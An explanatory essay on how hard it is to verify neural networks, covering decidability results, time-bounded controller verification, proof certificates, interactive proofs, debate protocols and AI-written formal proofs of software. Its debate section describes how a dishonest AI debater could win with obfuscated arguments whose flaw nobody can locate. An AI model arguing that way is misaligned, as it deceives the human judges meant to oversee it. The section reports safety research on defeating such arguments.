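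Verification with sine remains undecidable even though a search for a counterexample, unlike that formula, does not contain "for every". The search can be for numbers p, x and y such that p lies between 3 and 4, sin(p) = 0, sin(px) = 0, sin(py) = 0, and x and y solve a given equation. Since π is the only zero of sine between 3 and 4, p must be π, so x and y must be whole numbers. The same method works for any number of unknowns.

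This argument depends on having both multiplication and sine over an unlimited range. Karimov and colleagues report that the real numbers with addition, order and sine but no multiplication have a decidable theory if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Under the same condition, an unpublished result of Macintyre and Wilkie shows that the theory of the reals with multiplication, eˣ and sine restricted to a fixed range is also decidable. A model of a robot arm whose joints turn through less than a full circle needs sine only for a limited range of angles.

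Unlike sine, the exponential function never repeats. Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the real numbers with +, ×, < and eˣ are *o-minimal*. *Formalization of Model Theory in Lean* (Maranki, 2026) defines this to mean that every set of real numbers that a formula can define consists of finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula using these symbols can define them, and the proof that works for sine does not apply.

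O-minimality also limits how complicated a network's behaviour can be. Maranki's thesis contains a computer-checked proof of the monotonicity theorem, which says that the domain of any definable function of one variable can be split into finitely many intervals, on each of which the function is constant, always rising or always falling. So if an auditor varies one input of a sigmoid network and holds the others fixed, the output changes direction only finitely many times, however large the input becomes. With a unit that computed sine, it could change direction infinitely many times. O-minimality does not provide an algorithm for finding the intervals, however. It rules out the standard way of proving undecidability, but Tarski's question remains open.

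### Networks with smooth units

The sigmoid function σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and tanh has the same shape between −1 and 1. Isac and colleagues studied networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic function NLReLU(x) = ln(max(0, x) + 1). They proved that one algorithm can verify every such network if and only if the theory of the reals with eˣ is decidable. Whether that theory is decidable is Tarski's problem.

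One half of the proof translates the network into Tarski's vocabulary. A unit with input x and output y = σ(x) satisfies (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh and NLReLU have similar equations. A whole network therefore becomes a list of conditions that an algorithm for the theory could check.

For the other half, Isac and colleagues had to express multiplication with units that never multiply two inputs together. A verification query asks whether some inputs make the outputs meet a condition, and this makes it possible to use a function in reverse. To obtain the inverse sigmoid of x, the query adds an input a and requires σ(a) = x. It likewise adds an input b and requires tanh(b) = x. For any x between 0 and 1,

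ln x = a − 2b + ln(x + 1)

and NLReLU supplies the last term. At x = 0.5, for example, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and ln 1.5 is about 0.405, which gives −0.693, the logarithm of 0.5. For x above 1, NLReLU applied to x − 1 gives ln x directly.

Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the query can express that c is the product of two positive numbers u and v by requiring ln u + ln v = ln c. Negative numbers and zero need a few extra cases. With products and logarithms, a query can express every existential sentence that uses +, × and the function e^(1/(1+x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for those sentences would decide the entire theory with eˣ, including the sentences that contain "for every".

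If Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm exists for verifying all the networks in this theorem, so the theorem does not show that verifying sigmoid networks is undecidable. Isac and colleagues acknowledge that the second half of the proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they show that verification is no harder than Tarski's problem. It may be easier, and earlier work showed that verification is decidable for these networks when they have one hidden layer.

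A transformer's attention layers combine exponentials with products, so the same translation works for transformers in exact arithmetic on inputs of a fixed length. Rounding on real computers makes the question decidable but not easy. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits.

### What a tolerance restores

All the difficulty with eˣ comes from values that might be exactly 0, and an auditor rarely cares about exact equality. Suppose a network violates its specification if its output reaches 0. A checker with a tolerance of 0.1 reports either that no input brings the output to 0 or that some input brings it to at least −0.1. If the highest output is −0.05, both answers are true and the checker may give either one.

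Isac and colleagues cite an earlier result that this version of the problem is NP-complete for networks with *Lipschitz* units. A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, as is true of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Suppose that moving every input by at most 0.01 changes the network's output by at most 0.1. A grid with points 0.02 apart then has a point within that range of every possible input, and a single grid point can serve as a short certificate that the output gets near 0. If inputs lie between 0 and 1, the grid has 51 points along each direction. This gives about 345 million points for 5 inputs, which a computer can check, but more than 10^5,000 for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image.

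Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete without any tolerance, so adding one changes little. For sigmoid networks, there may be no algorithm that works without a tolerance, but with one the problem has the same worst-case difficulty as verifying ReLU networks.

Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proved a much more general result in 2012, which they called *delta-decidability*. It covers any function that a computer can calculate to as many digits as required, including eˣ, sine and the solutions of many differential equations. Every variable must stay within a bounded range, and the auditor chooses a tolerance δ above 0. This tolerance defines a slightly weaker version of the formula, in which "f(x) = 0" becomes "f(x) is within δ of 0" and "f(x) > 0" becomes "f(x) > −δ". For an existential formula, the algorithm always stops and correctly reports either that the original has no solution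 or that the weaker version has one.

The algorithm can divide the range into small cells and calculate bounds on every function in each cell. If the bounds rule out a solution in every cell, the original formula has none. If the bounds leave a possible solution in some cell and are tight enough there, every point in that cell satisfies the weaker formula. Making the cells smaller tightens the bounds until one of these cases applies. For existential formulas with functions a computer can calculate quickly, the problem is in NP.

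Sine can no longer encode whole numbers under these rules. The condition sin(πx) = 0 becomes "sin(πx) is within δ of 0", which both 3 and 3.0001 satisfy. The equation that x was supposed to solve also has to hold only approximately. In addition, a bounded range contains only finitely many whole numbers.

The auditor gives up the certainty that an alarm is real, because the answer "the weaker formula has a solution" may refer to a near miss. Suppose an insulin pump must never deliver more than ten units, and the highest dose it can calculate is exactly ten. The pump meets its specification, but no choice of δ will produce a proof, because a dose of ten is always above 10 − δ and so satisfies the weaker formula. An engineer can fix this by capping the dose at 9.9 and checking with δ = 0.05. A small enough δ will produce a proof for any system that meets its specification with room to spare,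 but nobody can say in advance how small δ has to be.

I think this is a good exchange in most physical settings. Sensors and motors have errors, so a system that is safe only if two quantities are exactly equal is not safe in practice. The exchange is worse where results must be exact, such as when a program checks a password or balances an account.

### Systems that run over time

A controller repeatedly reads the state of the physical system it controls (the plant) and chooses an action, to which the plant responds. This repetition can make questions about the system's behaviour undecidable, even when each step uses only very simple arithmetic.

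Siegelmann and Sontag's trick of storing a Turing machine's tape in two numbers, which they used for recurrent networks, works here too, with ordinary decimal digits. Let the tape hold only 0s and 1s, and let the whole-number part of x be the machine's state. The digits of x after the decimal point are the tape cells from the head rightwards, and the digits of y are the cells to the left of the head, nearest first. If the machine is in state 3, the cells from the head onwards hold 1, 0, 1, 1, and those to the left hold 0 and then 1, then x = 3.1011 and y = 0.01. Suppose the rule for state 3 and symbol 1 is to write 0, move right and go to state 5. The formulas

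x → 10x − 26 and y → y/10

carry this out, giving x = 5.011 and y = 0.001. They apply whenever x is between 3.1 and 3.2. Each of the machine's other rules becomes a similar pair of linear formulas for its own region of x and y.

Deciding whether the point (x, y) ever enters the region for the halting state is now the halting problem. The digits are only ever 0 or 1, which leaves gaps between the regions, so a ReLU network can compute all the formulas as one continuous function. Checking a single pass through this network is an ordinary verification problem, but no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether repeated passes will reach a given region. Physical equations can be just as expressive. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a paper on universal computation in fluid flows that follow the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force.

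These constructions need unlimited time and, like the recurrent networks, unlimited precision. If a specification covers only the first 50 steps of a piecewise-linear system, an auditor can chain 50 copies of the system into one larger network and verify that network.

A proof that a system will never reach a bad state usually uses an *invariant*, a set of states that contains the starting state but no bad state, and that no step leads out of. Busy Beaver deciders search for sets of this kind. Suppose a heating controller reduces the temperature error by a tenth every minute, and the error starts between −5 and 5 degrees. That range is an invariant, so the error will never reach 6 degrees.

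Karimov and colleagues describe how to search for invariants when every step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which is about the simplest rule that mixes several variables. If the system eventually enters the bad region, the number of steps certifies this, and if it never does, an invariant may certify that. When the bad region is defined by polynomials, an algorithm can determine whether an invariant definable in the vocabulary with eˣ exists, and construct it if so. When the region's definition also uses eˣ, the proof that the algorithm always stops assumes Schanuel's conjecture. Some safe systems have no invariant of this kind. For example, a point that moves around a circle without ever repeating its position may never hit a particular target, but any invariant would have to leave out infinitely many separate points, which o-minimality forbids.

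Other systems stay decidable because their continuous part is very limited. Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced *timed automata* in the early 1990s. A timed automaton has finitely many modes and some clocks that all run at the same speed. It can compare a clock with a whole number or reset the clock to zero. A pump that must wait at least 240 minutes between doses and sound an alarm within 2 minutes of a fault fits this description. The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but the future depends only on the whole minutes shown by each clock, up to the largest number in the rules, and on which clock will reach its next whole minute first, so there are finitely many cases to check. Deciding whether the system can reach a bad mode is PSPACE-complete.

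*Hybrid automata* are more general. In each mode the variables follow differential equations, as when a room cools with the heating off and warms with it on. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that reaching a bad mode remains decidable if each variable's rate of change stays between fixed limits in each mode and the variable resets whenever a change of mode changes those limits. This result can't be extended much, because giving a timed automaton even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and later resume, makes the problem undecidable in general. Stopwatches are needed to check requirements such as a limit on a motor's total running time.

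### Neural network controllers in 2026

Cars and aircraft follow equations too complicated for any of these decidable classes, so tools for checking them cover only a limited time and allow a margin of error. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual "friendly competition" on systems with neural network controllers. The round tested four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The organisers do not rank the tools.

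The networks are small and the time windows short, as these four benchmarks show.

| System | Controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 5 layers of 20 units | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front brakes |
| Cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight | 3 hidden ReLU layers | Keep all four state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds |
| Vehicle steering to a target | 1 hidden layer of 500 units | Reach a small region around the target within 10 seconds |
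| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 units | Avoid coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally |

A tool begins with a box that contains every allowed starting state. It bounds the network's output over that box, calculates a region that contains every state the plant could reach before the controller acts again, and repeats the process from that region. The car's controller acts every 0.1 seconds, so five seconds take 50 rounds. If none of the regions contains a bad state, the tool has proved that the system is safe for that period. But each region is somewhat larger than it needs to be, and the excess tends to build up, so a tool may fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Small starting boxes help limit the excess. In the steering benchmark, the initial speed varies only between 1.5 and 1.51.

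The equations for the cart and the steered vehicle contain sines, but this does not prevent verification in principle, because the angles stay in a limited range, the time is finite and the tools allow a margin of error. The resulting proof covers only the chosen time window, so an auditor would need a longer calculation or an invariant to rule out a collision in the sixth second.

A proof about a closed loop also depends on the model of the plant. The car benchmark represents air drag by a single coefficient, and inspecting the network's weights cannot show whether that is accurate. Sometimes the verification tool changes the model too. The benchmark controllers take a reading at fixed intervals and hold their output steady in between, but immrax can handle only controllers that react continuously, so its proofs are about a slightly different system.

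### Requirements without a formal predicate

Everything so far assumes that someone has already written the requirement as a formula. Writing that formula can be the hardest part, as Bollig explains. It is very difficult to state mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do it would probably not need a neural network to recognise dogs. People can formalise related properties, such as robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change the answer. But proving robustness does not show that a network recognises dogs, because a network that calls every picture a dog is also perfectly robust.

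Some informal requirements become formulas after a few decisions. Bollig mentions the rule that whenever a variable reaches a critical threshold, it must fall below it again in the near future. Once an engineer replaces "the near future" with "five minutes", a checker can use the rule. People may disagree about the number of minutes, but they agree that the phrase should be replaced with a length of time.

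The requirement that a chatbot's answer must not be misleading is hard to express as a formula. Suppose a patient asks whether a drug is safe, and the chatbot replies that nobody in the trial had a serious reaction. If the trial had only eight participants, the answer may be true but is likely to leave the patient with a false belief. A formula for "misleading" would have to account for the facts, what this patient already believes, what the patient will infer, and which false beliefs matter. There is no accepted vocabulary for these things, and two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether the answer was misleading. Decidability results concern sentences with a definite meaning, so they show neither that this requirement can be checked nor that it cannot.

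A developer can always replace a vague requirement such as honesty with a precise one. The specification could be that every answer about a drug includes the size of the trial, which a program can check from the text. But an answer can include that number and mislead in another way. Alternatively, a second neural network could score answers for honesty, and the specification could require a score above 0.9. This requirement is mathematically precise, and for small enough networks a verifier might prove that it holds for every input. But the proof would cover any dishonest answers that the second network wrongly scores above 0.9, and a search for high-scoring answers may well find those.

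Developers can also ask people to rate the answers. If nine out of ten readers find an answer misleading, that is evidence that it is, even if nobody can define "misleading". But applying the ratings to answers that nobody has read requires a statistical assumption about how similar those answers are to the rated ones.

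## When is a justification easier to check than the behaviour itself?

An auditor who cannot work out whether a system meets its specification may still be able to check someone else's argument that it does. A school can confirm in minutes that an exam timetable has no clashes, even if devising it took weeks. This may help less when the claim is that nothing will ever go wrong, because the argument for it can be extremely long, whereas a short argument is often enough to show that something can.

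### Certificates of failure and of safety

One input can prove that a network violates its specification, as 10 and 0 did for Bollig's small network, but a proof that it never will must cover every allowed input. Robustness claims and some explanations of single predictions also cover every allowed input.

Unless NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt, some ReLU networks that meet a linear specification have no short certificate of this that a checker could test quickly. Deciding whether a network meets such a specification is coNP-complete, and a 3-SAT formula with no solution can be encoded as a network that meets its specification. If every such network had a short certificate, that certificate would also show that the formula has no solution. Every problem in coNP would then be in NP, which would make the two classes equal.

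This conclusion applies to every kind of certificate, including formal proofs, tables of bounds and notes on what each weight does. Particular networks may still have short proofs, and weaker kinds of evidence, such as those the no-coincidence conjecture concerns, may still be possible.

Theorists have proved the limit for some methods of proof without relying on any conjecture. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, the method behind most logic solvers, needs exponentially many steps to prove that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes.

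### Safety proofs from network verifiers

A user can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but usually has to trust the verifier when it reports that a specification holds. This is why the organisers of the verification competition could not tell whether ACT's 200 "holds" verdicts were right. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can output a proof with a "holds" verdict.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the proof as a tree that copies the verifier's search. The tree branches wherever the verifier split a unit into "on" and "off", and each leaf is a case in which the verifier found that no counterexample was possible. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if some linear inequalities have no common solution, one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. Each leaf contains a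 list of these multipliers.

Take the specification that the output of Bollig's network stays below 11. A counterexample would need y ≥ 11. In the case where p and r are on and q is off,

y = 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07

and the allowed inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ 10 and x₂ ≥ 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 1.0783 and the second by 0.9511, then combining them, gives y ≤ 10.853, which contradicts y ≥ 11. The two multipliers certify this leaf. A verifier may have to solve a linear program to find such numbers, but the checker only multiplies and adds. The proof also records the bounds that the verifier derived along the way, such as q ≤ 11.3, and the checker confirms that each follows by a permitted rule.

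The proof in this example has three leaves. In general, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a proof's size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Suppose each leaf of a proof about a 300-unit network needs 1,000 multipliers of 8 bytes each. A million leaves would take up a manageable 8 gigabytes, but a full tree would have 2^300 leaves. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a way to shorten proofs after the verifier has found them. This reduces storage, but it cannot make every proof short unless NP equals coNP.

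These proofs also offer some protection against rounding errors. If a numerical error makes a verifier wrongly report that a specification holds, the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning, as *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains. The warning can be a false alarm, since the specification may hold even when the proof is flawed. In that case, a different solver may be able to replace the faulty part of the tree.

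The main benefit is that the user no longer has to trust the verifier. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) says that proving them correct is usually intractable. A proof checker is small enough to be proved sound.

### Why no formula limits the length of a proof

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A checker goes through the list in order, so the time it takes is roughly proportional to the proof's length. This relationship is less exact in proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), where a single short step can require a long calculation. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, warns that a sufficiently complicated proof can make the checker use vast amounts of memory.

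Checking a proof can be far quicker than watching the behaviour it describes. For example, a Coq proof shows that one five-state Turing machine never halts, though no computer could run the machine long enough to reach the start of its repeating pattern.

But for an undecidable theory, no computable function of a sentence's length limits how long its proof may have to be. Consider the sentences that ZFC can prove. If ZFC is consistent, no algorithm can decide which sentences these are. Now suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. The following procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable:

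1. Count the symbols in the sentence and compute f(n).
2. Go through every text of up to f(n) symbols and check whether it is a proof of the sentence.
3. Answer "provable" if one of them is, and "not provable" otherwise.

There are finitely many texts to check, so the procedure always stops. Since no such procedure can exist, neither can f.

In an undecidable theory, for any computable limit on proof length, even a tower of exponents as high as the sentence is long, some provable sentences have only longer proofs. A regulator could still refuse any program submitted without a proof of reasonable length, but could not conclude that a refused program is unsafe or has no proof. In a decidable theory, a computable limit exists because the record of the decision algorithm's run can serve as a proof, but the limit may be astronomically large.

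### Interactive proofs

A certificate is a fixed text. In an *interactive proof*, the checker instead questions a prover, choosing some questions at random and accepting a tiny chance of being fooled. The checker can then check claims for which no short certificate is known.

The central technique is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and colleagues developed around 1990. It lets a prover convince a checker of how many assignments satisfy a formula. The formula "a or b" is enough to show how it works. Let x and y be 1 or 0 according to whether a and b are true. The expression

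P(x, y) = x + y − xy

is 1 if either variable is 1, and 0 if both are 0. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum of P over the four combinations, 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. P also has values at other numbers, such as P(7, 5) = −23. These mean nothing as logic, but the checker can use them to expose a false claim.

The prover announces a total. It then sums P over y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x open, and sends the resulting formula, x + 1. The checker confirms that the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the announced total. It then picks x at random from 0 to 100, and the prover must justify the formula's value at that x in the same way. Once both variables have values, the checker computes P itself. The table shows an honest prover and a dishonest one, with 7 and 5 as the random choices.

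| Step | Honest prover, claiming 3 | Dishonest prover, claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends a formula in x | x + 1 | 2x + 1 |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed | 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed |
| Checker picks x = 7 | The formula gives 8 | The formula gives 15 |
| Prover sends a formula in y | 7 − 6y | 7 + y |
| Checker adds its values at 0 and 1 | 7 + 1 = 8, as required | 7 + 8 = 15, as required |
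| Checker picks y = 5 | The formula gives −23 | The formula gives 12 |
| Checker computes P(7, 5) = −23 | Accept | Reject |

A prover who claims 4 has to send a false formula, because the values of the true one add up to 3. Both formulas describe straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once, so the false formula gives the right value for at most one of the 101 possible choices of x. For any other choice, the prover has to defend a false value in the next round. Over the two rounds, the chance that the false claim is accepted is at most 2 in 101. Practical versions choose from a much larger range, which makes the chance negligible.

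For a formula with 300 variables, the checker needs 300 rounds and one evaluation of P, instead of 2^300 evaluations. If the prover establishes that the total is 0, the checker knows that no assignment satisfies the formula. A question about a ReLU network can be translated into a formula, so a short exchange can establish that a network has no counterexample.

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the checker takes polynomial time. Adi Shamir built on the sum-check protocol to prove that IP = PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time checker can therefore be convinced of the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

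The theorem keeps the checker's work small, but the prover still has to work out the answer. In the first round of the 300-variable example, the prover adds up 2^299 values of P for x = 0 and as many again for x = 1. No known method avoids exponential work in the worst case, so the protocol helps an auditor who cannot verify a network only if someone else can. The conversation also convinces only the person who made the random choices, because anyone who reads the transcript later cannot rule out that the prover knew the questions in advance.

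Two further theorems extend the range of claims that can be checked. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a checker who can question two provers separately, so that neither knows what the other was asked, can check any claim in NEXPTIME (MIP = NEXP). In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues announced a proof that if the provers share entangled quantum particles, the checker can confirm any true case of any semi-decidable problem, for example that a given program halts (MIP* = RE).

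The prover's task is much easier when the claim concerns a single run. *SafetyNets* (Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg, 2017) uses sum-check to let a cloud company prove to a customer that it ran an agreed neural network on the customer's input. The proof shows that the output came from that network, but not that the output is good.

### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that the answer is right. The checker is sound on every input, so no model can make it accept a wrong answer except with small probability. How often the model's proofs succeed depends on training, and they measure this as an average over typical inputs.

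One experiment used greatest common divisors. Given 252 and 198, the model should output 18 along with the coefficients 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must therefore also divide 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" trained small transformers on examples of proofs that a checker had accepted. One model gave the right answer almost every time, but proved it only about 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the checker accepted its proof raised this to about 78%. Training instead on examples that also spelled out the intermediate steps of the calculation raised it to about 96%.

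A user of such a model does not need to inspect the weights, because the checker tests each answer. But the user learns nothing about the next answer from this test, and may sometimes get an answer without a valid proof. The method also works only for tasks where somebody can write a sound checker, which is possible for arithmetic but not for deciding whether medical advice is misleading.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

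*AI Safety via Debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that only a person can check. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge rewards the one that seems more truthful and useful. A full argument may have too many steps for anyone to read, but if each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's case, the judge only has to examine one chain of claims and replies.

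"AI safety via debate" compares a debate between two AI systems to a game in which the judge sees one line of play. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE, as in an interactive proof. The paper also reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

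The comparison with PSPACE assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this assumption can fail, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater can present an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a false conclusion in which nobody, including its author, can feasibly find the faulty step.

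For example, let N be the product of two secret 500-digit primes. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to √N into a thousand ranges, and states for each range that no number in it divides N. Exactly one of these thousand statements is false. The honest debater can be sure that N is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding its factors. But no published method could factor N on ordinary computers, so the honest debater can only guess which statement is false, and will be wrong 999 times in a thousand.

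In this case the judge could also run the primality test, but most questions have no such test. If the judge accepts arguments in which the opponent cannot locate a flaw, dishonest debaters will win with obfuscated arguments. Rejecting those arguments would make honest debaters lose whenever a true conclusion needs a long argument of this kind.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have worked on protocols that avoid this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that an honest debater can win with only polynomial effort, even against a far more powerful opponent, if a polynomial-length, step-by-step computation leads to the right answer. The result does not help when the honest debater knows the answer but has no such computation to present.

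In their *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the second debater, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. In the factoring example, the estimator can spread its doubt evenly over the thousand ranges. A prover who does not know where the factor lies cannot reliably pick out a bad estimate, so the obfuscated argument stops working.

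"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the true claim has a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. Suppose a debater argues that a number N is prime by dividing its possible factors into a thousand ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. This argument is not stable even when N is prime, because a 0.1% doubt about each range adds up to serious doubt about the whole. An honest prover would need a different argument. It is not known how many of the claims that matter in practice have stable arguments. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play well, and training may not produce debaters who do.

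### AI-written proofs about software

A formal proof cannot be obfuscated in this way, because a program checks every step instead of choosing which ones to examine. The hard part has always been writing such proofs. Langley recalls that the team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the software. The proof was more than twenty times as long as the C code.

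AI models have changed this. Anthropic reports that in September 2026 its model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a similar effort for ordinary software, carried out with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

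The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by *fuzzing*, or feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test calls a library through a particular entry point. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a specification that no input crashes the program. Claude proved this for 239 entry points.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). The proofs treat each program as a single-threaded, self-contained file for RISC-V, a type of processor. They assume a fixed amount of memory and use a mathematical model of how Linux responds. Rocq's kernel checked every proof. The work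 took a few weeks.

Exhaustive testing is infeasible because there are more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 megabytes. The proofs are long, but far shorter than a list of those inputs would be. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of Rocq in total. A typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

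None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that works for every program. Claude could not prove every program correct, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the ones that remain unproved. In other cases Claude fixed bugs first and proved the corrected version, so anyone using the original version of one of these libraries does not have the guarantee until they install the fix.

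In November, Google DeepMind proved a more ambitious kind of property. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents to verify software from the messaging service Signal. The properties include that an outsider cannot forge messages and that stealing current keys does not reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small test program that uses Signal's library for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library, and that they leave out key generation. To check the specification, the team put two old bugs back into the software and proved that each one violated it.

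The software in both projects is conventional code with a structure its programmers designed. No comparable proof exists for a large language model, and Claude's ability to write proofs about a library does not help anyone verify Claude.

### What still has to be trusted

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if an AI model makes things up when writing a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Users still have to trust the components that Keles (2026) lists in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, which are the definitions, the model of the system, and the prover that checks the proof. A mistake in any of them can undermine a guarantee about all inputs.

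A flaw in a proof checker can let an invalid proof through, though Kleppmann thought this virtually impossible. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a tiny bogus proof that exploited a flaw in Lean. The proof relied on native_decide, a command that accepts a statement because a compiled program has returned "true", so a reader has to trust the compiler too. Lean's developers merged a fix for the main problem about three hours after the report. A careful reader would have been suspicious even before the fix, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom that native_decide had added. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

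A proof also assumes that its model of the machine is accurate. Proofs about source code depend on a description of the programming language and on a compiler that translates it correctly. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided both dependencies by working with compiled code, as did the security firm Zellic. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) believes Zellic's proof is the first published one to cover a complete Linux process running a common type of program on x86 processors. But Keles points out that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are still large and need checking themselves. OpenNET adds that Anthropic's model of the machine leaves out multithreading, the loading of shared libraries and hardware faults. Most computers also do not have RISC-V processors, so they run different compiled code from the code in the RISC-V proofs.

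Bugs turn up in the parts that a proof leaves out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a test that ran a verified program 105 million times with hostile inputs. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but it exposed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, including one in the supporting code that Lean programs run on.

The Signal proofs rest on a different kind of assumption, that the underlying encryption is hard to break. Nobody can currently prove this, because a proof that no efficient attacker can break public-key encryption would also prove that P differs from NP.

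The specification is usually the hardest component to check, since no program can compare it with what people want. A compression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy a specification that only required it not to crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In the Signal project, people had to approve a specification that, together with the description of the processor, ran to about 26,000 lines, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

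Testing can help show whether a formal description is accurate. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, in roughly 850 programs, all came from edge cases that were already known.

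## How hard is it to find and check an explanation of a network's internals?

No programmer designed the internals of a neural network, so an auditor needs an explanation of how the network works before they can get a proof of manageable length about its behaviour or learn why it made a decision. Researchers can use complexity theory to measure how hard explanations are to find and check, once they have defined exactly what counts as an explanation.

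### Questions about a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) began this line of work by formulating requests for an explanation as computational problems. In its example, a journal's machine-learning system rejects a paper. The editor might tell the author that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have got the paper accepted, or that the system rejects any paper of more than ten pages in small type, whatever it contains.

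Their models take inputs that are 0 or 1 and answer yes (1) or no (0). A majority vote of three inputs is a simple case. At (1, 1, 0) the answer is yes, and an auditor could ask:

- **What is the smallest change that flips the decision?** Changing one input is enough, since (0, 1, 0) gives no.
- **Is a given set of inputs a *sufficient reason*, meaning that it fixes the decision whatever the others are?** The first two inputs are, because two votes of 1 are already a majority. The first and third are not, because (1, 0, 0) gives no.
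- **What is the smallest sufficient reason?** It has two inputs, since one vote never guarantees a majority.
- **How many completions give a yes?** If only the first input stays at 1, the other two have four possible combinations, and three of them give yes.

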